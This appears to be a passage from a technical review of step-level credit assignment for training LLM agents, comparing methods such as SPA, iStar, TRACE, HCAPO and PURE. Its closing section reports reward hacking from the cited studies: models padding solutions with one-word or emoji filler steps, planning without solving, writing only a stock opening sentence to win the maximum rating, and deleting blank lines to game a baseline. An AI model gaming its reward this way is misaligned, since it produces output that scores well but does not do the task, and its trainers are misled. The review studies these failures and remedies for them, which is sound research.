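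Accuracy has risen since then but is still modest. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, SOAP, with methods that ask a language model to find the error. The table gives the percentage of runs in which SOAP and ErrorProbe, the strongest of these methods with GPT-4o, identified the labelled step.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | ErrorProbe with GPT-4o | SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B |
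|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | 126 | 38.6 | 47.6 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | 58 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| CORRECT-Error | 2,226 | 59.5 | 61.8 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 85 | 27.1 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 91 | 28.3 | 23.2 |

Each test used half of the runs, so 34.5 percent on the hand-crafted systems corresponds to ten runs out of 29.

SOAP learns from failed runs whose steps are not labelled, although it needs some step labels to choose its settings. It represents each step by a language model's internal activations and gives a high error score to steps that deviate from the usual pattern. It then adds part of each step's score to the earlier steps it attends to. This corrects for what Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination, where the consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake itself. In one Who&When run,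 a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps on recovery attempts that also went wrong.

Exact value differences avoid this problem, because the value can't fall further once a run is already lost. A learned predictor's output, however, may stay high until an error message appears, so the drop comes at a step after the real mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, also reports accuracy with a tolerance of a fixed number of steps. This measure can distinguish a slightly late drop from one in an unrelated part of the run.

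Oh and colleagues used Who&When to test a step signal derived from outcome-based training instead of step labels. They identified the step with the lowest progress advantage as the error. On the hand-crafted systems, this method rivalled AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find such errors. However, they chose the rule for combining token scores separately for each application, so the method may perform worse on a new task. The runs also came from existing multi-agent systems, so the log-ratio compared two models on text that other models may have written.

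Even exact advantages can disagree with correct labels, because an annotator compares a step with what the agent could have done, while an advantage compares it with the agent's average behaviour. If the agent in the mug task always opens the drawer, the value is 0 from the start, so opening the drawer has an advantage of 0 even though it makes the run fail. A label also identifies only one step in a failed run, so it doesn't measure the size of a contribution or identify idle steps in successful runs.

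The labels have their own errors. For *TrajErrBench*, a benchmark in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming runs, which averaged 120. In 8 percent of the programming runs, no two annotators chose the same step.

Deliberately inserting errors avoids disagreements between annotators. According to *ReCast* (2026), each of the 12,326 runs in Who&When Pro was made by inserting an error into a successful run, and was kept only if it then failed. But the insertion can leave traces that make the error easier to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one subset, a text game, no reasoning follows the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7 percent of the time.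 In AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a classifier that reads one turn at a time ties with GPT-4.1 overall, but it does better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step as the error is right 67 to 96 percent of the time on the benchmarks examined. Tests of step contributions therefore need to use simple rules like this one as a baseline and report results for natural failures separately.

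### Replacing a step and rerunning

An experiment can measure a step's effect without anyone's judgement about which step was at fault. Canale and Soulis describe the procedure for failed runs in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop:

1. Restore the environment to the state before the chosen step by repeating the recorded actions, and check that every reply matches the record exactly.
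2. Execute a replacement action and let the same agent finish the task several times.
3. Restore the state again, execute the original action and let the agent finish the same number of times.
4. Subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the replacement.

Rerunning the original action serves as a control, because the agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent rarely repaired by itself. In these cases, rerunning the original action succeeded 3.5 percent of the time on average.

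The choice of replacement action determines what the experiment measures. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) samples the replacement from the agent's own policy. The success rate with the replacement estimates $V(h_{t-1})$, and the success rate with the original action estimates $Q(h_{t-1}, a_t)$, so the second minus the first estimates the advantage. The environment replies afresh in every rerun, so luck in its replies averages out. A value difference includes the luck of the original reply, so to check one, a developer has to restore the state after that reply.

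Changing one step at a time can miss steps that work together. When the agent in the mug task opens the drawer and skips the wash, changing only one of those choices still gives a score of 0. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore includes a Shapley estimator for interacting steps and tests it on synthetic runs with known causes.

Canale and Soulis instead let another model choose which step to change and the best replacement it could find, so their score measures whether changing one action could have saved the run. They tested 13 models on 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps, with five reruns of each action. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though the differences between the models were not statistically significant. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Always choosing the last step does well on some labelled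 benchmarks, but in this experiment it lowered a strong model's result by 17.1 points.

A successful repair does not prove that the replaced step caused the failure. If the agent can still exchange the wrong mug for the right one, replacing a later step could make the run succeed even though the mistake was opening the drawer. This also applies to *CausalFlow* (2026), which found a successful repair for 68 to 84 percent of the steps it identified as causing failures, depending on the benchmark. Canale and Soulis also point out that earlier work of this kind, including *CausalFlow*, reports no placebo.

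The main practical difficulty is noise. With $n$ independent reruns and a true success rate of $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 11 percentage points for 20 reruns at a success rate of one half. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 16 points. In the mug task, opening the cupboard has a true advantage of 25 points, but with 20 reruns of each kind the standard error is about 15 points, so even this large effect could be missed. To distinguish an effect of 5 points from zero at two standard errors, a developer would need about 800 reruns of each action.

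Checking every step also takes a lot of computation. In a run of 50 steps, rerunning both the original step and its replacement 20 times at each point takes about 51,000 further steps if every rerun also ends at step 50. That equals 1,020 complete runs. The environment also has to be restorable. Oh and colleagues note that agents may take irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file, which developers can repeat safely only in a sandbox.

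Developers can run fewer experiments by testing a random sample of steps from many runs. They can then group the steps by predicted contribution and check whether groups with larger predictions have larger measured effects. Averaging over 100 steps reduces the 16-point error to 1.6 points. The correlation across individual steps would still look weak, even if the predicted contributions were exact. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measurement has an error of 16 points, exact contributions would have a correlation of only about 0.53 with the measurements.

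## Training an agent on step contributions

Training experiments count how many tasks an agent completes after training, so they measure the combined effect of the step contributions and the algorithm that uses them. An agent may still learn from inaccurate contributions, and it may gain little from accurate ones if the training procedure uses them poorly.

### The training loop

Most methods repeat five stages:

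1. The current agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the environment scores each finished run.
2. A scorer assigns a contribution to every step.
3. The algorithm converts the contributions into an advantage for each action, either with GAE and a critic or by comparing several runs of the same instruction.
4. An update, usually PPO's clipped one, makes actions with positive advantages more likely. The environment's replies do not count in this update, because the agent does not choose them.
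5. The developers retrain the scorer on the new runs or leave it unchanged, and the next round begins.

In the mug task, one round with PPO's usual clipping might raise the probabilities of opening the cupboard and washing the right mug from 0.5 to 0.6 each. The agent then succeeds in 36 percent of runs instead of 25 percent. In a successful run, the exact contribution of opening the cupboard falls from 0.25 to 0.24, and that of washing the mug falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A scorer trained only on runs from before this update still gives the old contributions.

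### Replacing the terminal score or keeping it

SPA replaces the terminal score with the contributions, while iStar, TRACE and AttnSR keep the score and add step credits to it. If the contributions sum exactly to the score, adding them with weight $w$ multiplies every total reward by $1+w$, so both choices rank all policies the same way.

Keeping the final score in the reward also keeps its noise. When the agent opens the cupboard but skips the wash, opening the cupboard gets −0.25 from the score (0 minus the average of 0.25) and +0.25 from its own contribution, so the two cancel. The idle step in a successful run still gets +0.75.

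In return, the score partly protects against bad contributions if their weight is small. The reversed split from earlier gives −1 for opening the cupboard and +1 for opening the drawer, while the score gives +0.25 and −0.25 on average. With equal weights, the agent learns to open the drawer. It learns to open the cupboard only if the contributions have less than a quarter of the score's weight.

Tao and colleagues found a similar trade-off for TRACE on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. As they raised the weight of the step credits, accuracy rose from 33.6 to 35.6 percent, then fell to 34.5 and finally 31.1 percent. Without step credits, GRPO reached 30.0 percent.

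When the two signals are combined also matters. iStar computes one advantage from the final scores and another from the step rewards, then adds the two. Liu and colleagues compared this with adding the step rewards to the score before computing any advantage, using WebShop and a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent sees the board as an image.

| Training signal | WebShop success (%) | Sokoban success (%) |
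|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Step rewards added to the score first | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| One reward per token instead of per step | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Separate advantages, then added (iStar) | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Each figure comes from a single training run. Sokoban also has its own step rewards, such as a point for pushing a box onto a target and a small penalty for every move. Training on these instead of the learned rewards gave 87.5 percent, so having a reward at every step does not by itself explain iStar's result.

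### A frozen or a refreshed scorer

Wang and colleagues train SPA's scorer once, on runs collected when the agent had only been trained to imitate experts, and they don't describe updating the scorer later. iStar retrains its scorer in every round, on the same runs used to train the agent.

A frozen scorer can limit how much an agent improves. Suppose the agent in the mug task can also ask a housemate for the mug at step 1, which leads to success 60 percent of the time whatever the agent does next. The scorer learned from the first agent, which succeeds only half the time after opening the cupboard, so it rates asking the housemate higher. If the algorithm credits each action only with its own contribution, the agent will learn to ask the housemate, even though opening the cupboard and always washing the mug would succeed every time.

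Retraining the scorer can correct this, as long as the agent still opens the cupboard often enough to learn to wash the mug. The predicted score after opening the cupboard then rises towards 1 and passes 0.6. Crediting each action with all later contributions would also favour opening the cupboard once the agent reliably washes the mug, even with a frozen scorer, but it would bring back the noise from later steps.

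Liu and colleagues argue that training both models on the same runs keeps the step rewards suited to the agent's current behaviour. Their ablations do not include a frozen scorer, so they do not measure how much retraining contributes. TRACE keeps its reference model frozen, and using a later checkpoint made little difference. Accuracy was 35.6 percent with the initial model and 36.1 percent with the checkpoint from training step 200. The reference model estimates how well the transcript supports the known answer, which depends less on the agent's skill than a prediction of success does.

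### How normalization changes the totals

Many algorithms standardize step rewards by subtracting their mean $\mu$ over a group of runs and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma$. If the contributions of a run with $T$ steps add up to its score, the standardized ones add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\hat c_t - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{R(\tau) - T\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting the mean contribution from each step makes a run's total depend on its length. For example, suppose a group has two successful runs, one with 5 steps and one with 15, and each run's contributions add up to 1. The mean contribution is 0.1, so the totals become +0.5 and −0.5, even though the two results are equally good.

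Subtracting the mean $\mu$ does no harm if each action's weight is its own standardized contribution, as in iStar's step advantage. The mean then acts as a baseline, and its effect cancels on average, apart from a small effect that remains because each step is included in the mean. But if the algorithm treats the standardized numbers as rewards and sums them from each step onwards, it subtracts the mean again for every remaining step. When $\mu$ is negative, this adds a bonus for each of those steps, so the agent can increase its total by taking longer. An algorithm that sums rewards should therefore compute the sums first and standardize the resulting advantages.

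### SPA on ALFWorld

Wang and colleagues train the agent with PPO on the contributions plus the half point for each executable action. They update only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and leave the original model unchanged. In their main test, the agent attempts 134 ALFWorld tasks that differ from the training tasks and always chooses its most probable next word.

| Training method | Tasks solved | Success (%) | Executable actions (%) |
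|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of experts only | 98 | 73.1 | 89.9 |
| GRPO | 95 | 70.9 | not given |
| PPO with the terminal score | 99 | 73.9 | 90.4 |
| Best earlier methods (ArCHer, StepAgent, RAGEN) | 101 each | 75.4 | 88.6 to 91.5 |
| SPA | 106 | 79.1 | 93.7 |
| SPA without the progress term | 104 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| SPA without the executability term | 104 | 77.6 | 91.1 |

Reinforcement learning with the terminal score hardly helped here. The agent trained with PPO solved one more task than the starting agent, and the one trained with GRPO solved three fewer. The agent trained with SPA solved eight more than the starting agent.

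The test has only 134 tasks, too few to measure differences of this size precisely. A success rate of 79 percent on those tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. SPA's lead over PPO is 5.2 points, about the same as the standard error of the difference between two independent rates.

A paired comparison could be more precise because all the agents attempted the same tasks. It counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. Against each of the three best earlier methods, SPA would do best on this test if it had solved all 101 of that method's tasks and five more. An exact two-sided test would then give a p-value of 0.0625, so no results with these totals could be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Against PPO, the best case would give 0.016, but the published totals do not show how close the actual results came to it. Neither calculation includes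 variation between training runs.

Removing either part of SPA's reward reduces the number of tasks solved by two, which is too small a difference to show that the progress term helps. Removing the executability term has a clearer effect on the behaviour it targets, lowering the share of executable actions from 93.7 to 91.1 percent. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they restored the terminal score when they removed the progress term. If they did not, that version of the agent solved 104 tasks with a reward that contained no direct information about success.

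SPA's advantage varies with the kind of task. It had the highest success rate of the compared methods on tasks that involve placing one object or heating something, and tied for the highest on tasks with two objects. On cooling tasks, SPA and PPO each solved 13 of 21, while ArCHer solved 18.

The comparison with PPO also does not control for the number of runs. SPA first collects 28,510 exploration runs to train its scorer, while PPO needs none. RFT, which trains by imitation on expert demonstrations and successful exploration runs, solved 100 tasks.

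### SPA's other benchmarks and controls

On WebShop, SPA reached 64.1 percent, 1.1 points more than RAGEN, the next best method. Wang and colleagues call this a success rate, but 64.1 percent of the 200 test tasks is not a whole number of tasks. It may be an average score, because WebShop gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements. On VirtualHome, SPA solved 53.4 percent of 247 tasks and RAGEN 52.1 percent, a difference of about three tasks. SPA also had the highest share of executable actions there, at 81.6 percent. The sampling error is more than three points on both benchmarks, so neither lead is reliable evidence of an improvement.

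Wang and colleagues also replaced SPA's rewards on ALFWorld with three alternatives:

- a rollout-based reward, which estimates each step's worth by continuing the run from that point
- a random number between 0 and 1 at each step
- an equal share of the terminal score at each step

SPA had the highest success rate, followed by the rollout-based reward. Random and equal rewards did about as well as ordinary PPO or worse.

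The random control's rewards average 0.5 per step whether or not the agent succeeds, so a failed run of 20 steps earns about 10 points and a successful run of eight steps earns about 4. A fairer control would split the terminal score randomly among the steps, because that would keep the ranking of runs and change only how each run's score is divided.

SPA's relative gain over PPO tended to grow with the length of the run, from a loss on runs of up to four steps to a gain of 25 percent on runs of 25 to 29 steps. This fits the idea that dividing the score helps most when the score arrives late. However, few of the 134 tasks are likely to take 25 steps or more, and solving five of them instead of four would be a gain of 25 percent. These runs are also longer than the 20 steps that Wang and colleagues list as ALFWorld's maximum, so 20 may be the maximum in the training data rather than the limit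 in the test.

### Results of iStar, TRACE and AttnSR

The three methods that keep the terminal score report gains over the same algorithm without step credits:

| Method | Starting model | Benchmark | Score only (%) | With step credits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iStar | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 77.4 (RLOO) | 86.5 |
| iStar | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Sokoban | 86.3 (RLOO) | 91.7 |
| TRACE | Qwen3-4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0 (GRPO) | 35.6 |
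| TRACE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.4 (GRPO) | 42.6 |
| AttnSR | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 91.2 (PPO) | 97.1 |
| AttnSR | Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 28.6 (PPO) | 30.9 |
| AttnSR | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 40.2 (PPO) | 41.0 |

RLOO, like GRPO, compares several runs of the same instruction, but it measures each score against the average of the other runs.

iStar's figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 2.8 points on WebShop and 1.2 on Sokoban. Liu and colleagues report the best validation result of each run, which tends to flatter methods whose results fluctuate. On WebShop, iStar needed 105 training steps to reach the final score of plain RLOO, about half as many. The closest competitor there was GiGPO, with 84.1 percent. GiGPO compares actions that different runs took from the same state, so it also grades individual steps.

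Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which each speaker has a private goal and GPT-4o grades from 0 to 10 how well the speaker achieved it. No program can check these results. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, iStar raised the average grade on the hard scenarios from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2 and 7 percent, though the paper's introduction gives them as 14 and 48 percent.

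In TRACE's main result, the smaller model's score rose from 7.2 to 35.6 percent. GRPO alone accounts for 22.8 of those 28.4 points, and the step credits add the other 5.6. For the larger model, the step credits add 6.2 points. Averaged over BrowseComp-Plus and three open-web benchmarks, TRACE beat GRPO by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 5.6 with the larger. Tao and colleagues caution that their ablations are single training runs, so small differences indicate only the direction of an effect.

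*AttnSR* includes the most careful statistical analysis of the three papers. On the 274 ALFWorld tasks, AttnSR solved 20 that PPO did not, and PPO solved 4 that AttnSR did not (p = 0.002). The gain on ScienceWorld (p = 0.040) is not significant after correcting for testing three benchmarks. WebShop shows no detectable gain, and the average score there fell from 70.7 to 69.7. The test accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs, because each method was trained only once.

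One of the paper's controls replaces attention with a simple rule that gives more credit to later steps. It reached 92.3 percent on ALFWorld, about one point more than PPO. The comparison depended heavily on when the test took place, with the control 7 points ahead of PPO after the first epoch and 10 points behind after the third. In further ALFWorld runs, TARL, which uses a language model to judge each turn, solved 265 tasks, one fewer than AttnSR.

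### Hindsight methods

Hindsight credit assignment starts from the runs that succeeded. It compares how probable an action is among those runs with how probable it is under the policy in general. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it:

$$\rho(h_{t-1}, a_t) = \frac{P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, \text{success})}{\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})} = \frac{Q(h_{t-1}, a_t)}{V(h_{t-1})}.$$

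In the mug task, the agent opens the cupboard in every successful run but in only half of all runs, so the ratio is 2. Dividing the values gives the same result, $0.5/0.25 = 2$.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate the ratio with the agent's own language model. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and recomputes the probability of each recorded action. It divides each probability by the average over the run, multiplies by the discounted score, standardizes the product, and adds it to GRPO's advantage. The extra computation takes 8.3 percent of the training time. Multiplying by the score gives every step of a run that scores 0 a hindsight value of 0, so the method cannot credit the agent for correctly opening the cupboard if it later skipped the wash.

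With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO solved 91.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6 and 66.1 percent for GRPO. It beat GiGPO by only 0.6 and 1.0 points, which is well within the variation between training runs. Spreading each step's credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9 percent. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers and used the same settings.

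*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that estimates the chances of success without a language model. The method merges eight runs of the same task into a graph, as Cheng and colleagues' GraphGPO does, and computes a discounted chance of success for each state from how often the runs took each action. A step's credit is the change in the logarithm of that chance. This change exactly equals the logarithm of the ratio above only if an action always has the same result.

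With Qwen2.5-7B, GraphHCA solved 96.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.4 percent for GRPO and 94.1 percent for GraphGPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 95.7, 71.1 and 91.0 percent, respectively. All are averages over three training runs. On WebShop, GraphHCA and GraphGPO both reached 81.3 percent with the smaller model. The graph computation took less than 0.1 percent of the training time.

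An ablation supports averaging over what the agent usually does next. Zhu and colleagues gradually shifted GraphHCA from using the average continuation to using the best one, which ranks states the same way as GraphGPO's shortest-path distance. With this change, GraphHCA's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.7 to 90.1 percent, close to GraphGPO's rate.

GraphHCA standardizes its credits separately for each state, which removes information about how much a decision matters. If the runs take two actions equally often from the same state, the better one gets +1 and the other −1, whether their chances of success differ by 50 percentage points or one. The logarithm can also distort the spacing between credits. In a group with one run of each kind in the mug task, washing the right mug gets about +0.9, skipping the wash −1.7 and looking around +0.4. The logarithm penalizes failure so heavily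 that looking around gets above-average credit even though it changes nothing.

### Differences between baselines

Results from different papers are not comparable, even with the same benchmark and starting model. Four of the papers tested GRPO on WebShop with Qwen2.5-7B or cited such a result:

| Paper's method | GRPO in the same paper (%) | The method itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnSR | 37.8 | 41.0 |
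| HCAPO | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 75.4 | 82.4 |
| iStar | 80.1 | 86.5 |

The methods rank in the same order as their baselines, and the baselines differ by far more than any method gains over its own baseline. For example, HCAPO's result is below the GRPO baseline in the GraphHCA paper. The papers differ in amount of training, test tasks and rules for choosing a checkpoint, so only comparisons within a paper can show what the step credits add.

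Adding rewards at every turn does not always help. In an experiment published in April 2026, turn-level rewards from a simulating model gave no consistent gain over one score per run. That model had not learned its rewards from the outcomes of runs, so the result is a reason for caution about turn-level rewards in general but only weak evidence about outcome predictors.

### The sum condition in these experiments

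None of the six methods trains on step rewards that add up exactly to the terminal score:

| Method | Terminal score | Total of the step credits |
|---|---|---|
| SPA | Replaced | The predicted score plus half the number of executable actions |
| iStar | Kept | The log-ratio of the whole run, before standardization |
| TRACE | Kept | The reference model's progress towards the answer, before averaging over later calls |
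| AttnSR | Kept | A number between −0.25 and 0.25 |
| HCAPO | Kept | The score times the number of steps, before clipping, discounting and standardization |
| GraphHCA | Kept | The change in the logarithm of the chance of success, before standardization |

Some of these methods nearly satisfy the condition. SPA without the executability term satisfies it to the extent that its scorer is accurate. GraphHCA's unstandardized credits give every success on a task the same total and every failure a lower total, so when scores are 0 or 1, they rank policies for that task in the same order as the score does. AttnSR's added rewards can change the ranking, but when scores are 0 or 1, a success always totals at least 1 and a failure at most 0.

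SPA's control, which gives every step an equal reward, satisfies the condition exactly but did no better than PPO. The right total is therefore not enough to improve training. The way it is divided among the steps also has to provide information about them.

A smaller experiment in *AttnSR* multiplies GRPO's advantage by a different factor for each step, chosen so that the average over the run stays the same. With a three-billion-parameter model, this raised the number of solved ALFWorld tasks from 34 to 55 out of 274. Each version had one training run, and about a third of the test runs ended in formatting errors.

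TRACE's ablation compares credits that telescope with credits that do not. On BrowseComp-Plus, plain changes in the answer's log-probability, which telescope, gave 32.4 percent. Dividing each change by the remaining gap, which breaks the telescoping, gave 34.6 percent, and the log-ratio, which telescopes, gave 35.5 percent. Telescoping does not explain the order of these scores. This evidence is indirect because TRACE averages over later calls, which breaks the telescoping in the final rewards even when the original credits telescope.

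None of these experiments directly tests the effect of RUDDER's correction term, which makes the step rewards in each episode add up to the terminal score. That would require training two agents with the same scorer and applying the correction to only one of them.

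## How agents exploit step contributions and the score behind them

Training makes any behaviour that earns reward more likely, even if it doesn't complete the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. With step contributions, it can happen in two ways. The scorer may credit useless steps even when the terminal score is right, so the agent learns to produce more of them. Or the terminal score may be wrong, for instance because the agent altered the test that grades it, and then even exact contributions reward the wrong steps.

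### Why exact contributions cannot be farmed

Suppose the agent in the mug task can put the right mug back in the cupboard and start again. With exact value differences, taking the mug out gives a reward of 0.25 because the predicted score rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Putting it back gives a reward of -0.25 because the prediction falls to 0.25 again, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the detour. If a scorer instead gave 0.25 every time the agent took out the right mug, four repetitions would earn as much as completing the task.

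A learned scorer's small errors can add up over a run. If it gives each idle step 0.02 instead of 0, 50 idle steps earn as much as a full success. Such an error barely raises the training loss. SPA's runs on ALFWorld average eight steps, and if two of them are idle, the total is off by 0.04 and the squared error is only 0.0016. The error becomes large only after the agent learns to add idle steps, and a scorer trained once on older runs has no such runs in its training data.

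Taking differences between predictions limits how much total reward an agent can gain by inflating them. If predictions stay between 0 and 1, they can't drift above 1, and a correction like RUDDER's subtracts any excess at the end. But an algorithm that weights each action only by its own contribution would still reinforce idle steps that raise the prediction.

### Filler steps in mathematics

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed farming directly in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small language model with PPO on mathematics problems, using a reward for a correct final answer plus a learned rating for every step. To train the step scorer, they labelled a step correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

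The agent learned to add steps of a single word, such as "nothing", or an emoji. In one example, these steps received ratings of 0.12 to 0.20, and the whole solution collected 146 points. A correct answer earned 5 points, about as much as 33 filler steps.

These ratings measure how promising the solution looks so far, so they are closer to values than to changes in value. Adding them up rewards the agent again at every step for progress it made only once.

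Gao, Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first caps the ratings by replacing each rating $r_t$ with $\min(r_t - \eta, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold, so no step earns a positive reward and extra steps cannot raise the total. The second gives each step its own rating minus the next step's rating. From any step onwards, these rewards add up to that step's rating, however many steps follow. Value differences subtract in the opposite order, so here the total is the first step's rating plus the reward for the answer. This breaks the sum condition by at most 1 point.

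| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 |
| Plus step ratings | 11.2 after one epoch |
| Plus standardized step ratings | 29.7 after two epochs, 12.4 after five |
| Plus capped ratings | 30.3 |
| Plus differences | 30.7 |
| Plus capped ratings and differences | 31.4 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but even together they gained less than one point over the answer reward alone. Standardizing the ratings only delayed the problem. Dividing by the length of the solution or subtracting a fixed penalty for each step did not rule it out either, because both could still reward artificially padded solutions more than the originals. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists capping and differencing among the techniques against repetition.

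### PURE and the minimum rule

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute this exploitation to summing step rewards. They trained a scorer on steps people had labelled correct or incorrect. It achieved an F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the best earlier model in their comparison.

Ordinary reinforcement learning values a step by the sum of its own reward and all later ones. In one training example, the model wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. The scorer gave the planning high scores and the wrong calculations low scores, so the update made planning more likely and the wrong calculations less likely. The model learned to plan without solving the problem. The run collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training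 to about 30 percent. Training also collapsed at step 25 when a tenth of the problems carried an extra reward for the correct answer.

Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest rating, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_T) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

If a solution has four steps rated 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, the first step has a return of 1.6 under summation, although the solution contains an error. Under PURE, the first three steps have a return of −0.6 and the last has 0. Adding a filler step rated 0.5 would raise the sum to 2.1 but leave the minimum, which PURE uses, at −0.6.

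In practice, PURE reweights the ratings and leaves the rest of the training code as it was:

$$r_t^* = \frac{e^{-r_t/\kappa}}{\sum_i e^{-r_i/\kappa}}\; r_t ,$$

with $\kappa = 0.1$. Nearly all the weight goes to the lowest rating, and the algorithm then sums the new rewards as usual. Despite the paper's title, PURE therefore still sums. Its step rewards add up to approximately the worst rating in the solution, where a return-equivalent scheme would make them add up to the terminal score.

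The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of each run's best checkpoint on the five benchmarks. In the last column, a tenth of the problems had verified answers.

| Model | Before training | Verified answers only | Step ratings only | Step ratings and some verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

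With the minimum rule, step ratings did about as well as verified answers, and needed only about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. Combining the two was best for every model. However, the 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is fragile, because 4.5 points of it come from AMC23, a test of 40 problems on which the model went from 24 correct answers to 33. For the same model with step ratings only, the paper reports an average of 49.3, but its five benchmark results average 48.3.

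The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In the run that used only step ratings, the ratings kept rising after training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer processes text from left to right, so its rating of such a step can't reflect whether a solution follows. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues saw this behavior in all their experiments without verified answers.

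They also found that the model gamed the baseline, which was the average reward per step of the other solutions. Subtracting this baseline took more reward from solutions with more steps, so the model left out the blank lines between steps, and its whole solution counted as a single step.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) reports an even faster collapse with another scorer that rates a solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the model received the maximum rating for every problem by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so its worst step gets a perfect rating. Ratings from a second scorer, which estimates the chance of success, rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. The rise in ratings is the evidence of hacking, since low accuracy is expected when a model with 1.5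 billion parameters attempts competition problems. Rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43 percent of the gain in rating, so much of the gain had come from style.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reuses PURE's training recipe with other scorers. In some runs, the agent hacked the reward so quickly that the paper gives no result for them.

### Whether the argument applies under the sum condition

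PURE's argument against summing step rewards applies when the step ratings have no fixed relation to the final result. The total can then grow with every well-rated step, even if the answer is wrong or missing. When step contributions must add up to a verified score, that score fixes their total. A solution that only plans scores 0, like any other failure, so if its first steps receive 0.6 in total, the last step must receive −0.6.

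Applying the minimum rule to such contributions would remove this protection. Suppose the agent could return from the drawer and try the cupboard. If it opens the drawer, then tries the cupboard and succeeds, its worst step could be the same as if it had opened the drawer and given up. The minimum rule would then rate the two runs equally, although the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.

The argument still partly applies when the condition holds only approximately. SPA's totals can be too high on unfamiliar runs, and its bonus for executable actions grows with the length of the run. In both cases, an agent could raise its total by adding steps, as in the experiments with summed ratings.

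### Keeping the terminal score and retraining the scorer

The mathematics experiments show that adding the terminal score to the reward is not enough to prevent exploitation. Gao, Xu and colleagues gave a correct answer five times the weight of a single rating, and the agent still produced filler instead. In PURE's experiments, verified answers helped only when combined with the minimum rule. The sum of the step credits also has to be bounded, as in AttnSR.

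Even bounded step credits can reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO and kept the verified score in every run. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 14.5 percent without step credits. It fell to 13.3 percent with the log-ratio scorer trained on totals and rose to 16.3 percent with their scorer trained on every prefix.

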